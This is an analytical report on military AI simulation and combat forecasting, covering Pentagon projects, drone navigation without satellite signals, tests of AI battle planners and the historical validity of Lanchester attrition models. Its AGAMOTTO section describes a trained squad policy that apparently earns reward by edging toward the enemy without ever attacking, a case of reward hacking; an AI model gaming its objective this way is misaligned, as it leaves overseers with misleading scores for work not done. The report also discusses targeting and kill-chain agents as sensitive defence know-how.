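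The Department of War's *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance* describes the project as AI-enabled simulation with "sim-dev and sim-ops feedback loops", and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which ran it, uses the same wording. This probably means that developers test a system in simulation, improve it and test it again, while military units supply field data and receive new tactics in return.

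Cameron Stanley, the head of that office, gave Congress a little more detail in May. His *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026) describes Ender's Foundry as an advanced simulation environment for improving how people and machines work together and for developing new tactics. DARPA is a partner, and the simulation draws on data from live exercises.

Analysts could use exercise data to correct a number in a simulation's hand-written rules, such as the distance at which an operator loses contact with a drone. Engineers could instead train a network on the data to predict what follows from each order, which would make the network a world model. Stanley did not specify which method the project uses. Exercises can produce clean records of who ordered what and what happened next, which is useful for training. But the "enemy" is usually another friendly unit playing a part, and no one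 is under real fire.

A related project, Agent Network, is about using AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it. The published description does not specify which steps an agent may take without approval.

Stanley told Congress that all seven projects had started, but gave no results for Ender's Foundry. On 18 November 2026, the department announced that Stanley's office would become the Super Intelligence Office, according to Soldier Systems' *Department of War Redesignates CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The administration prefers the term "Super Intelligence" for artificial intelligence in general, so the new name does not mean that the office has a system more capable than people.

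The U.S. Air Force and the company Code Metal built WarMatrix, an AI-enabled wargaming system. The Air Force showcased it in a two-week wargame that ended on 27 March 2026 and had more than 150 participants from several services and allied countries (U.S. Air Force, *USAF GE 26 showcases new AI-enabled WarMatrix wargaming capability*, 2026). In August, Code Metal (2026) announced an $80 million agreement to develop it further. The company describes the product as adding AI to simulations the department has spent decades on. This suggests that WarMatrix is a layer of AI over hand-built combat simulators, used for analysis and planning.

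### The Mindgame tournament

In October 2026, the Marine Corps announced a tournament in which people would compete against an AI-controlled opponent. *Military service members to square off against AI in ‘Mindgame’ tournament* (Harper, 2026) reports that the battles would involve drone swarms and aircraft-carrier groups, and that play was scheduled from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027. Military personnel, government civilians and defence contractors could apply.

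The battles take place in Command Professional Edition, a combat simulator. The company Strategy Robot supplied the computer opponent. According to the Marine Corps, the opponent uses computational game theory rather than a script to generate and evaluate courses of action, anticipate the players' actions and change its strategy during the battle. It therefore chooses its own actions, but only within the game. After each battle, players can discuss their performance with a language model that has access to the game data.

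In this event, a hand-built simulator determines what happens, a game-playing program chooses one side's moves, and a language model comments afterwards. It is unclear from the public description whether Strategy Robot's program also learned a model of its own.

Human opponents make Mindgame a harder test than many laboratory experiments. *SOM*, for example, drew its opponents from a set chosen in advance, whereas a Marine lieutenant can try something that no developer considered and tell the other players if it works. But if Command's rules overrate a certain missile, both sides will learn to rely on it.

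### Steering a drone without satellite navigation

Jamming drowns out the satellite signals that most drones use to find their position, and spoofing replaces them with false ones. Both are routine on the front line in Ukraine. According to Tran, older attack drones fall back on dead reckoning, which estimates position from the drone's own motion, and newer ones try to match camera images to the terrain below.

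Errors in dead reckoning accumulate. A drone flying at 30 metres per second covers 18 kilometres in ten minutes. If its estimate of its speed is 2% too high, it will be 360 metres short of its estimated position. Terrain matching can correct the error, but open water and fresh snow have few features to match, and shelling can change the landscape after it has been mapped.

Prediction can combine the two methods. The drone first uses its last estimated state and last command to predict its present state, then compares what its sensors should record there with what they do record:

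$$\hat z_t^- = f(\hat z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$$

$$\hat z_t = \hat z_t^- + K\left(o_t - g(\hat z_t^-)\right)$$

Here $f$ predicts the drone's movement, $g$ predicts the sensor reading at the new position, $o_t$ is the actual reading, and $K$ sets how far the drone corrects its estimate when the predicted and actual readings differ. Suppose the drone predicts it is 1,000 metres along a valley, but a landmark sighting puts it at 940. If $K$ is 0.5, the drone revises its estimate to 970.

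Engineers have used this kind of calculation for decades with hand-written equations for $f$ and $g$. In a learned version, neural networks trained on flight data and video would replace those equations. The network for $f$ might learn how gusts or a damaged propeller affect the drone's movement, and the network for $g$ how a line of trees should look from an unfamiliar angle. Tran expects a world model to close much of the gap left by the cruder methods by giving the drone a richer picture of its surroundings from its own sensors, but does not cite a drone that already flies this way. Even a good model would drift if the sensors found nothing recognisable for long enough.

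The same model could also help the drone choose a route by predicting the results of several possible turns, but it would have to do so quickly. V-JEPA 2-AC, Meta's model for robot arms, needed 16 seconds to choose each action. A drone flying at 30 metres per second would travel 480 metres in that time. Stanley notes that many of the drones used in Ukraine cost less than $1,000, which leaves little money for an onboard computer. A cheap drone would need a far smaller model, or a policy that developers had trained beforehand.

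A drone that can find its own way doesn't need a radio link for steering, but its operator may have relied on that link to call off an attack. Better navigation can therefore remove the last chance to reconsider, even when a person has chosen the target.

### Training AI pilots in simulation

Developers train AI pilots in simulators, where they can crash thousands of times without destroying a real aircraft. Developers start with a policy that flies badly, reward it for staying airborne, holding formation or escaping a missile, and adjust it after each batch of simulated flights. They vary the wind, the sensors and the opponent so that the policy does not depend on one set of conditions. They then test it on a real aircraft and use any differences from the simulated flights to correct the simulator.

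The simulator in this process can be hand-built, because the equations of flight are well understood and manufacturers have wind-tunnel and test-flight data for their own aircraft. Learned models are more useful where nobody has good equations, such as for predicting how a camera image changes in smoke or how another pilot reacts to being followed.

The best evidence that learned simulators can serve this purpose comes from civilian projects. Tran describes how Wayve, a British self-driving company, uses a world model to generate rare road events, such as emergency braking and sudden cut-ins, for training and testing driving software. Google DeepMind put SIMA 2, an agent trained on commercial video games, into unfamiliar worlds generated by Genie 3, where it could find its way around, follow instructions and complete tasks. Air combat is much harder than either because the aircraft move faster,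 opponents are trying to kill each other and real engagements are too rare to provide much footage.

Uncrewed aircraft do not necessarily need a learned model of what will happen next. The RUC-60, a project to refit existing aircraft to carry Army supplies without a crew, uses an autonomous pilot system called Captain. Its developer, Near Earth Autonomy, describes Captain as deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. Such a system acts without continuous remote control, yet its developer can reproduce a failure exactly, which makes testing much easier. Soldier Systems reports that the company plans a series of flights in 2027.

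The United States is also developing drone swarms. Stanley describes Swarm Forge, one of the seven pace-setting projects, as a programme for semi-autonomous swarms that is already in testing. The department analyses training and combat footage to identify enemy equipment and coordinate large swarms. Such footage could be used to train a world model, but recognising a tank in a video is a different task from predicting where it will go if a drone attacks.

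### Chinese interest, and the claim of a Chinese lead

At the 2025 China Embodied AI Conference, Chinese researchers published a list of 15 key research directions for AI systems with physical bodies, such as robots, and building world models was one of them. Tran calls the list the country's first systematic roadmap for the field.

Tran also asserts that China holds "a deliberate, state-backed lead" in world models. The argument rests largely on data from China's many automated factories, whose sensors record physical actions and their results. Companies elsewhere cannot easily obtain such records. Tran cites a March 2026 analysis in which the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, warns that American export controls restrict chips but not this industrial data.

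The data argument is plausible for factory robots but much weaker for war, because welding data contain no information about how a battalion behaves under fire. And the best-known general-purpose world models, including Genie, Cosmos and V-JEPA 2, come from American companies. A lead in industrial data could still give China better robots and drones, which would matter on a battlefield even if its generals could not predict battles any better.

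The People's Liberation Army is pursuing what it calls "intelligentization", which Tran says prioritises autonomous systems and combining operations across land, sea, air and other domains. A joint report by two American organisations, Strider Technologies and the Special Competitive Studies Project, quoted in Defense One, finds that Chinese AI companies are increasingly developing products for security purposes, including combat simulation and AI-assisted decision-making. Some of these companies have already sold to the military.

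This is reasonable evidence of interest and of some purchases, but it does not show whether the simulations are learned or hand-built, whether commanders use them outside exercises, or how well they work. China has a particular reason to want simulated experience because it has not fought a major war since 1979. That also leaves it with few recent battles of its own to check a simulator against.

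American officials cite AI competition with China as a reason to hurry. Admiral Samuel Paparo, the head of Indo-Pacific Command, told a conference in May 2025 that the outcome would depend on who "employs the better models, faster, more extensively, across the force". Stanley makes a related argument about infrastructure, citing expert estimates that the Chinese state has invested $150–300 billion in energy and computing for AI in recent decades, compared with tens of billions in coordinated federal investment in the United States.

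### The case for use

Proponents talk most about speed. Bryce Goodman, who led Thunderforge at the Defense Innovation Unit, argued that planning methods are decades old and cannot keep up with modern war, according to Breaking Defense. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said at the launch of the Department of War's strategy that "speed defines victory in the AI era."

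Stanley's written statement credits the Maven Smart System and a shared data platform with enabling strikes on more than 13,000 targets in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran in 2026, and with cutting "targeting timelines from days into seconds". It also reports that the time needed to synchronise targeting across the region fell from weeks to hours. These are the department's own figures for its own products. Maven combines sensor data and detects objects, which helps people find out what is there now, whereas a world model would predict what happens if they attack it. The figures are therefore evidence that software can shorten a military process, but they don't show that anyone can forecast a battle.

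What a headquarters does with the time it saves also matters. If software collects the bridge data in ten minutes, the staff can spend the rest of the day questioning the plan, or the commander can attack a day earlier. According to Breaking Defense, the Pentagon hopes to give everyone at headquarters more time to think. Goodman's stated aim of letting decision-makers operate at the pace of emerging conflicts is closer to attacking earlier.

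The argument for simulating many options goes back to Deep Green. A staff that prepares two options has no ready answer if the enemy responds in a third way, while software can follow thousands of combinations and keep a reply for many of them. Surdu claimed only that with more options ready, commanders "should be surprised much less frequently". No officer can read thousands of possible futures, so the benefit depends on the software showing them the few that matter when they need them. Surdu also hoped that the software would reveal indirect effects. A commander who blows up a bridge may not have considered that friendly supplies will stop or that local people will be unable to get to work.

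Simulators could also let armed forces make their mistakes on a computer first. DARPA linked Deep Green to saving lives, and rehearsal is one of the main attractions for Indo-Pacific Command. Stephenson told Defense One that the command does not have enough forces to represent the Chinese navy in an exercise, so it has to simulate some of the enemy forces. The case for rehearsing in simulation is strongest for problems that depend on arithmetic, and weaker for a plan that works only if the enemy panics. For example, a simulator can show that a plan leaves the tanks without fuel on the third day, without any information about the enemy's intentions.

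Proponents can fairly reply that commanders have to predict the enemy with or without software, and that their alternative to an imperfect forecast is often a colonel's guess. According to AFCEA, when Deep Green was still a plan, Surdu proposed judging it by whether its warnings would come early enough for a headquarters to perform better than it would unaided. That is a suitable standard, and applying it requires an experiment in which comparable staffs face the same opponent, some with the software and some without.

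## What have tests of AI-simulated battle plans found?

Each public experiment makes only part of that comparison. The US Air Force and Army have compared plans made by software with plans made by human staffs, but they graded the plans on whether they looked workable, not on whether they beat an enemy. Researchers at Zhengzhou University in China and at West Point have tested machine-made plans against a simulated enemy, but did not test human plans in the same way. Better tests may exist in secret. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) attributes the lack of public information about systems that automate the whole planning process to security restrictions.

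### Software against human staffs

In September 2025, the Air Force gave the same problems to military personnel from the United States, Canada and Britain and to AI tools from several development teams. The problems ranged from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled Navy ship. People typically took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and 48% of these were "viable and tactically valid". The best AI tool took less than a minute and scored 97% (Henley, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*). A plan was viable, roughly, if it could work with the available fuel and forces (Richards and Arrington, 2026, *The Machine Staff*). One officer who took part called some of the AI plans "about 80% solutions".

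Several features of the test favoured the software. Colonel John Ohlund, who ran it, describes them in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately chose unfamiliar problems and put the operators under stress. Both sides received about 20 pages of briefing material, which people, unlike the software, forgot under pressure. The company behind the winning tool had also cleaned up the spreadsheets and converted the written material into a form its software could use. The 97% is the best tool's score, while the 48% is for people in general, so a fairer match would set the best tool against the best human crew. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

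An earlier round that summer had a narrower task, matching aircraft and weapons to targets. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that software produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds and human crews produced three in about 16 minutes, a 400-fold difference in speed. Some of the software's plans would not have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude gives the example of the software choosing an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. Such mistakes are hard to spot because the rest of the plan can be sensible.

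The September round is weak evidence that developers have fixed this problem. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so staff added its effects by hand. Henley's examples of those effects are airfield closures and delays, neither of which would reveal that an infrared weapon had been aimed into cloud.

The Army's Command and General Staff College tested *mission analysis*, in which a staff works out what its orders require before anyone proposes a plan. Fourteen students did the analysis in about five hours with little help from AI. Two students with AI agents took two hours, including an hour to set up the agents, so they used roughly 4 person-hours of labour compared with 70 for the larger group. Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026), by an instructor and a student at the college, rates the AI team's brief as 60% equivalent to the human one, or 90% if slides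 that depended on maps and diagrams are excluded.

A score of 100% on that scale means an exact match with the fourteen students' brief, so the AI team lost marks for any difference, even an improvement. The article describes the AI's problem and mission statements as better than the students'. It also reports that the AI brief left out some elements, such as risk assessments, because of gaps in the agents' instructions.

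Omissions were also the main weakness in a much larger test. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) gave twenty language models the documents for ten invented crises and checked their briefs against 1,257 points written by experts. Most of the team works for Scale AI, the lead contractor on Thunderforge. The best model got 62% of the points right. Models had a pass rate of 72% at carrying forward limits stated in the documents, but only 31% at identifying what the commander would need to know before deciding and 38% at identifying where the decisions would arise. The last two tasks are the parts of mission analysis closest to prediction. No human staff took the test, so a real headquarters might score higher or lower than 62%.

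A flawed plan can also mislead the people who receive it. Early in a July 2025 wargame at the Army War College, a team asked Scale AI's Donovan system for a solution. Half an hour into the game, the players realised that the plan ignored limits on their resources, but one of them still defended it because "the machine said it was okay". Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, call this evidence anecdotal.

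### IFPV's predicting enemy

A workable plan can still lose, and testing for this requires a simulated enemy that reacts, which many simulations lack. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (Schubert, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) searches for the best places to put a battalion's platoons among 14 areas on a Swedish peninsula. Ten platoons can be arranged in nearly 300 billion ways, and the search cuts this to about 4,500 trials. But the enemy follows fixed routes however the fighting goes, so the search finds placements that work well against an enemy that doesn't adapt. The simulation also decides each battle using loss tables from a US Army school, and it ignores terrain and weather.

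In *IFPV*, the Zhengzhou experiment from May 2026, the enemy tries to anticipate the attackers. Language models write the plan, a hand-built combat simulator determines what happens, and a learned model guides the defence.

The attackers have bombers and fighters and must destroy a command centre behind layers of air defence. One language-model agent proposes routes, another estimates each route's duration, losses and chance of success, and a third writes a timed list of movements and missile launches. A rule-based checker sends back plans that break the limits on resources or timing. The attackers then follow the finished plan exactly, while the defenders react. Each battle lasts at most 20 simulated seconds and takes place on a flat map of 260 by 160 units.

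In the simulator, a weapon's chance of hitting is

$$p_{\text{eff}} = p_{\text{base}}\left(\alpha + \beta\left(1 - \frac{d}{R}\right)\right)$$

where $p_{\text{base}}$ is its basic chance, $d$ is the distance to the target, $R$ is the weapon's maximum range, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ add up to 1. If the basic chance is 60% and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.5, the weapon hits 60% of the time at point-blank range, 45% at half range and 30% at the limit. Every success rate in the experiment depends on rules like this one.

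To build the defenders' model, the researchers further trained Qwen3-8B, a small general-purpose language model, on records of battles in the simulator. They gave extra weight to errors about bombers and other valuable targets. According to the paper's equations, the model predicts future positions from past ones and chooses the defenders' most likely next action given that history. The paper calls it a world model, but this is a loose use of the term because the model does not compare what would follow from different actions.

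The model trained on the simulator had an average position error of 0.18, compared with 0.95 for the best of seven general-purpose language models. Those seven had not been trained on the simulator, so the result mainly shows that such training helps. A harder test would compare the model with a formula that assumes each aircraft keeps its present speed and heading, which can work well over short intervals.

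More importantly, the researchers trained and tested the model in the same simulator, so the 0.18 measures only how well the model copies that simulator, including its mistakes, and not how well the simulator matches real war. The experiment also did not measure what engineers call the *sim-to-real gap*, the loss of performance when something learned in simulation is used in the real world.

The three-agent planner's plans succeeded in 61% of battles, compared with 49% for the next-best planner, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro working alone. If each rate is based on the 100 repetitions the appendix lists at each of two difficulty levels, the 12-point lead has a margin of error of about ten points from chance alone, so the lead is probably real but its size is uncertain. Dividing the work among agents also helped against a simpler enemy, raising the success rate from 72% with a single language model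 to 86%.

The researchers then ran other planners' plans against three versions of the enemy. One followed fixed rules, one used the general-purpose language model GLM-5, and one used the specially trained model. The attackers' success rates were:

| Author of the plan | Difficulty | Rule-based enemy | GLM-5 as enemy | Enemy with trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Easy | 58.7% | 100% | 48.0% |
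| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Difficult | 54.7% | 73.3% | 50.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Easy | 53.3% | 53.3% | 44.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Difficult | 65.3% | 100% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | Easy | 6.7% | 66.7% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | Difficult | 4.0% | 33.3% | 1.3% |

The trained model was the toughest enemy in every row, usually by a small margin. Across these six comparisons and two more with plans by GLM-5, the average "suppression rate", the share of battles in which the plan failed, rose from 66.2% against the rule-based enemy to 71.5% against the trained model, a relative increase of about 8%. The paper's abstract gives the increase as 31.8%, which the detailed results don't support.

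GLM-5 was a much weaker enemy than one that followed fixed rules. At the easy level, Qwen's plans almost always failed against the fixed rules but succeeded two times in three against GLM-5. A staff that asked an ordinary language model to play the enemy could have approved a very bad plan.

Adding a trained model did not always make the enemy harder to beat. The researchers trained another version without the extra weight on valuable targets and tried it on seven plans. One plan succeeded 62% of the time against an enemy with no such model, 90% against the unweighted version and 53% against the weighted one. The researchers suspect that decoys fooled the unweighted version. The plan was the same in all three tests, so a success rate means little without a description of the enemy the plan faced.

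Human experts also ranked seven plans by reading them, and their order matched the simulator's except that they swapped the top two. A language model placed four of the seven differently from the simulator. The paper treats the simulator's order as correct and concludes that expert judgement cannot fully replace simulation. But seven plans is a very small sample, and it would be equally fair to conclude that the experts would have lost little by skipping the simulator.

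The simulator's state records positions, health, ammunition and combat events such as shots and hits, but it includes no civilians. The overall score rises when the target is destroyed and falls for aircraft lost, ammunition used and departures from the planned path. The same strike would therefore score equally beside a crowded hospital or in an empty field, although a real commander has a legal duty to spare civilians.

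### AGAMOTTO and the squad that did not attack

An objective can also reward the wrong behaviour, as may have happened at the US Army Cyber Institute at West Point. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a prototype for leaders of small units, who often have only a few hours to plan. A leader would draw a plan in the Army's existing mapping software, then either watch it play out in a combat simulator or ask for a better plan.

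Simulating a plan worked on a small scale. A simulated squad followed the route its leader had drawn, which could help estimate how long a march would take or at what range a fight might start. But the simulated soldiers could not take cover in buildings, send scouts ahead or call for artillery.

To generate new plans, the system trained a policy by trial and error in the hand-built simulator. There was no learned world model. About ten soldiers faced about ten enemies in a copy of a mock village at the Army's training centre in California, with orders to destroy the enemy squad. The policy received only the squad's own position and the expected position of its objective. Corbett used one desktop computer costing $4,000 to $5,000, ran the simulation at 50 times normal speed and set a limit of six hours. The rewards were:

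| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Destroying the enemy squad, which ends the episode | +5 |
| Losing the whole friendly squad, which ends the episode | −5 |
| Killing one enemy | +0.45 |
| Losing one friendly soldier | −0.50 |
| Moving closer to the enemy, per decision | +0.002 |
| Moving away from the enemy, per decision | −0.0008 |
| Hitting an obstacle | −0.002 |

An episode that reached 5,000 steps ended with no further reward or penalty. Corbett trained a baseline and four variations, all within the time limit:

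| Training variant | Average reward | Minutes | Enemy kills per episode | Friendly losses per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 7.75 | 229 | 0 | 0 |
| No bonus for exploring | 8.20 | 155 | 0 | 0 |
| Slower learning rate | 1.77 | 209 | 0 | 1 |
| Shorter horizon | 8.66 | 212 | 0 | 0 |
| No rewards for squad kills and losses | 2.04 | 211 | 1 | 0.5 |

None of the five variants met the standard for success, and four killed nobody. The variant with the shorter horizon had the highest reward and no friendly casualties, so a leader who looked only at those two measures would choose it, even though its squad never carried out the mission.

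Corbett thinks that training settled too early on a plan that beat small variations on itself but was much worse than a very different plan. Another possible explanation, based on the reward table and not offered by Corbett, is that the squad could earn more by edging closer to the enemy than by destroying it. If each of the 5,000 steps counts as a decision, a squad that moves closer every time earns 5,000 × 0.002 = 10 points. Destroying the enemy squad earns 5 points, or 9.5 with the rewards for ten individual kills, and ends the episode, so the squad stops earning points for getting closer.

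Attacking is also risky. Suppose a squad approaches the enemy for 1,000 steps, earning 2 points, and then either wins without losses or is wiped out without killing anyone. Its total would be 11.5 points if it won and −8 if it lost. The squad would need a 92% chance of victory for attacking to match, on average, the 10 points it could earn by creeping forward and never fighting.

The results fit this explanation fairly well. In the three variants that scored between 7.75 and 8.66, nobody on either side died. Without kills, moving closer is the only event in the table that earns points, so a score of 8.66 requires at least 4,330 such moves. The squad would not need that much ground, because a step forward and a step back together earn 0.0012. Pacing back and forth for a whole episode would earn 3 points.

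The training method discounts future rewards by 1% per step, which makes this arithmetic inconclusive. With that discount, moving closer forever is worth only 0.2 points, and a guaranteed 5-point victory is worth more than that once it is within about 320 steps. A squad close to the enemy should therefore prefer to attack if it expects to win. Farther away, the steady reward for moving closer is worth more than the victory, so the squad has little reason to hurry.

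The result for the variant without rewards for squad kills and losses is harder to explain. This variant still rewarded the squad for getting closer, yet its squad was the only one that killed anyone. Perhaps the penalties for casualties had discouraged the other squads from fighting. The difference could also be chance, because Corbett reports one set of figures per variant and this kind of training can vary a lot from run to run.

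The two explanations need different fixes. Corbett suggests starting from the leader's own plan and improving it with a method called AWAC, which is still untested in this system. That could help if training had missed a better plan. But AWAC would use the same mission rewards, so if the squad gets more reward for creeping than for attacking, it could learn to creep again. An easy check would be to reward the squad only once for each metre it gains, and then repeat the baseline.

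## Can combat be predicted well enough to plan by?

With better rewards, Corbett's squad might learn to attack, but it would still fight by the simulator's rules. Testing whether those rules resemble combat requires *validation*, which means checking a model's predictions against real events. Analysts have seldom done this for whole battles because, as Bracken's *Lanchester models of the Ardennes campaign* (1995) points out, daily records from both sides are very rare. Most public tests examine a few equations that date from the First World War and that many hand-built combat simulators still use in some form to calculate losses.

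### Lanchester's equations at Iwo Jima

Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, wanted to show why an army should concentrate its forces. In ancient battles, Lanchester reasoned, soldiers fought one against one, whereas soldiers with guns can all aim at the same target. A side's losses should then depend on how many enemies are shooting at it. If the two sides have $x$ and $y$ soldiers,

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -a\,y \qquad\qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = -b\,x$$

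where $a$ is the number of opponents that one soldier on side $y$ puts out of action per day, and $b$ is the same figure for a soldier on side $x$. Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that $bx^2 - ay^2$ stays constant throughout the battle, which gives the *square law* its name. An army that doubles its numbers becomes four times as strong, while one that doubles each soldier's effectiveness becomes only twice as strong.

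*A Verification of Lanchester's Law* (Engel, 1954) tested the equations on the American capture of Iwo Jima in 1945, and *Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law Using Battle of Iwo Jima* (Stymfal, 2022) repeated the work with modern computers. About 21,500 Japanese soldiers faced 54,000 Americans, who received 6,000 reinforcements on the third day and 13,000 on the sixth. Engel's values for the daily losses each soldier inflicted were 0.0544 for the Japanese ($a$) and 0.0106 for the Americans ($b$). The equations therefore predict first-day losses of about 1,170 Americans (0.0544 × 21,500) and 570 Japanese (0.0106 × 54,000). Each defender did roughly five times as much damage as each attacker, but in the equations a side's strength grows with the square of its numbers. The defenders could therefore match only about 48,700 attackers (21,500 times the square root of 0.0544/0.0106),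 fewer than had landed.

Engel's curve closely matches the number of Americans in action. Its R² is 0.994, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than guessing the average. This fit is less impressive than it sounds because Engel chose $a$ and $b$ after the battle to match it, and had Japanese troop numbers only for the beginning and the end. The number of troops remaining also tends to fall smoothly, so many smooth curves will fit it.

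Stymfal found that two rival laws also scored above 0.90. Under the *linear law*, a side's losses depend on both sides' numbers multiplied together, as when soldiers fire into an area without aiming at anyone. Under the *logarithmic law*, they depend only on the side's own numbers. The choice between these laws matters a great deal to a planner. Suppose that the Americans had been deciding whether to land 73,000 troops at once or only 50,000. Engel's values for the square law, and Stymfal's best-fitting values for the other two, give these American losses:

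| Law | R² at Iwo Jima | Losses if 73,000 land | Losses if 50,000 land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.99 | 19,000 | 39,000 |
| Linear | 0.90 | 22,000 | 22,000 |
| Logarithmic | 0.94 | 24,000 | 16,000 |

The first two rows assume a fight to the last defender, and the third covers the 36 days the battle lasted. A smaller landing doubles the losses, leaves them unchanged or cuts them by a third, depending on which law is right. All three laws describe the real battle well, so a model can fit what happened and still predict poorly what would have happened under another plan.

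### Kursk and the Ardennes

Better data became available in 1989, with a database on the German offensive in the Ardennes in the winter of 1944–45, and in 1996, with one on the 1943 tank battle of Kursk. The Kursk database draws on German and Russian archives and gives both sides' strength and losses for each of 15 days. *Exploring the Validation of Lanchester Equations for the Battle of Kursk* (Dinges, 2001) used it to test predictions of daily losses, which are harder to match than a smooth total. When only the units that were fighting were counted, the linear law had an R² of 0.62, the logarithmic law 0.54 and the square law 0.29.

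Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, concluded that none of the three Lanchester laws fits either battle particularly well, and that all three give about the same result with the right coefficients. In an earlier study of ten days of the Ardennes campaign, Bracken had favoured the linear law. Fricker's *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) added the remaining days and the air sorties, and found that neither the linear nor the square law fitted.

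*Putting the art before the force* (Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce, 2010) reports the most damaging result. An earlier study had split Kursk into four phases, such as the German attack on prepared defences and the later withdrawal, and fitted the laws to each phase separately. R² rose to about 0.8 for all three laws, but it was also 0.8 for a model that had no equations and guessed the average loss for the phase. Knowing what kind of fighting took place was as useful as knowing how many soldiers took part, and a planner may not know in advance what kind of fighting there will be.

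These tests cover one part of a combat simulator. Tests of complete simulators are even rarer, and the Dupuy Institute's *The Use of the Two Campaign Data Bases* (2019) reports that nobody has used the Kursk data to test one.

### The "base of sand"

The best-known criticism of combat models came from people who built them. *The Base of Sand Problem* (Davis and Blumenthal, 1991), a paper for the research organisation RAND, argued that the Pentagon was spending heavily on computing power and networks for its simulations and far too little on finding out whether their assumptions about combat were true. Another RAND analyst, John Stockfish, had already called in 1975 for a major shift of talent from building models to empirical work, as quoted in the Dupuy Institute's *Wargaming Multi-Domain Battle* (2017).

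Davis and Blumenthal describe wargames whose plausible rules misled the officers who played them. Some games divided the map into hexagons and gave each one the average terrain of its area, so a region with one good road through it could look impassable. Others understated the value of surprise, speed and attacks on the flank. Officers came away believing that an offensive fails without a big advantage in numbers. When policymakers asked in 1989 how few divisions NATO could safely keep, the analysts' answers ranged from 15 to 45.

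The paper also states that the outcomes of past battles were unrelated to the raw ratio of forces. Analysts could make sense of the data only after adjusting the numbers for terrain, preparation, training and organisation. Some of those adjustments depend on facts nobody knows before the battle, so the models are better at describing past battles than predicting future ones.

Davis and Blumenthal wrote that military organisations often accepted a new model because it produced the same results as the old one, only faster. The fast copies of existing simulators that DARPA has discussed would also inherit those simulators' weak empirical basis.

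### Forecasts of the 1991 Gulf War

Before the American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in early 1991, several people put numbers on the likely cost in American casualties. Anderson (2020), in *Forecasting Approaches in Operations Desert Shield and Desert Storm*, and the Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the 1990-1991 Gulf War Forecasts* (2016) together allow this comparison:

| Forecaster | Method | US casualties |
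|---|---|---|
| US Third Army | Army loss tables and computer exercises | 20,000 in the first five days |
| Joshua Epstein | Combat model | 3,000–16,000 |
| Barry Posen | Loss rates from earlier wars | 4,000–10,000 |
| Trevor Dupuy | Combat model based on past battles | 3,337 |
| John Mearsheimer | Judgement, without a numerical model | Fewer than 1,000 killed |
| **Outcome** | | **519, including 102 killed** |

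Third Army's predicted losses were nearly 40 times too high. Anderson explains that Army planners worked from tables of daily losses as a percentage of a unit's strength. A division attacking a fortified zone was expected to lose 6.3% on the first day and 3.2% on each day after that, or nearly a fifth of its soldiers in five days. These percentages came mainly from the First World War and the Korean War, and they didn't account for how good the enemy was. Dupuy used a much larger set of battles and tried to measure morale, leadership and training, but his model's prediction was still more than six times too high.

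Anderson concludes that better quantitative methods would have helped Third Army, and the gap between 20,000 and 3,337 supports this. Yet Mearsheimer came closest without a model, by judging how much better the coalition's troops were than Iraq's. His result is weak evidence that judgement beats models, because "fewer than 1,000 killed" is a loose prediction about a single war. Like the others, he failed to foresee the long air campaign before the ground war.

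More historical data might not have made the forecasts accurate. According to *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (Biddle, 1997), the coalition lost soldiers at less than a tenth of the rate of the Israelis in 1967, the most successful precedent that forecasters had used. Biddle calls the result "wholly unpredicted beforehand" and attributes it to the combination of skilled troops and new technology, which no earlier war contained. A model trained on those earlier wars would have had to predict an outcome far outside its data.

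### The attack on Kyiv

Forecasts for Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 erred in the opposite direction, expecting too easy a victory for the attacker. Most public forecasts were human judgements, not simulator output, so they test how predictable the war was more than the accuracy of any model. Three months before the invasion, scholars at the think tank CSIS wrote that Russian forces would probably "overrun Kiev in a matter of hours" (quoted in The Bulwark, *How Did the Experts Get Ukraine So Wrong?*). Some American intelligence officials reportedly expected the city to fall within days (Renz, 2023, *Western Estimates of Russian Military Capabilities and the Invasion of Ukraine*).

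Russia's own forecast was also wrong. *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia's Invasion of Ukraine* (Zabrodskyi, Watling and colleagues, 2022) uses captured orders and Ukrainian military data to reconstruct Russia's plan to invade Ukraine over ten days. Deception drew Ukrainian forces away from Kyiv, and the Russians outnumbered the defenders north of the city by 12 to 1. Under the square law, each defender would have had to be 144 times as effective as each attacker to make the fight even. But the law assumes that everyone present can fight, and the secrecy that made the deception work had also left Russian units unprepared to carry out the plan. Massed fire from two Ukrainian artillery brigades blunted the attack.

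O'Brien, in *The Russia-Ukraine War*, calls experts' judgements of both armies "wildly at variance with reality" and wants a thorough study of why they failed. Renz replies that many specialists had warned against exaggerating Russia's strength, and that a quick Russian victory was never a consensus forecast. Renz also doubts that better analysis would fix the problem, because morale, leadership and corruption change over time and their effects depend on the particular war. A staff that entered morale into a simulator as a number would have little basis for choosing 0.4 over 0.8.

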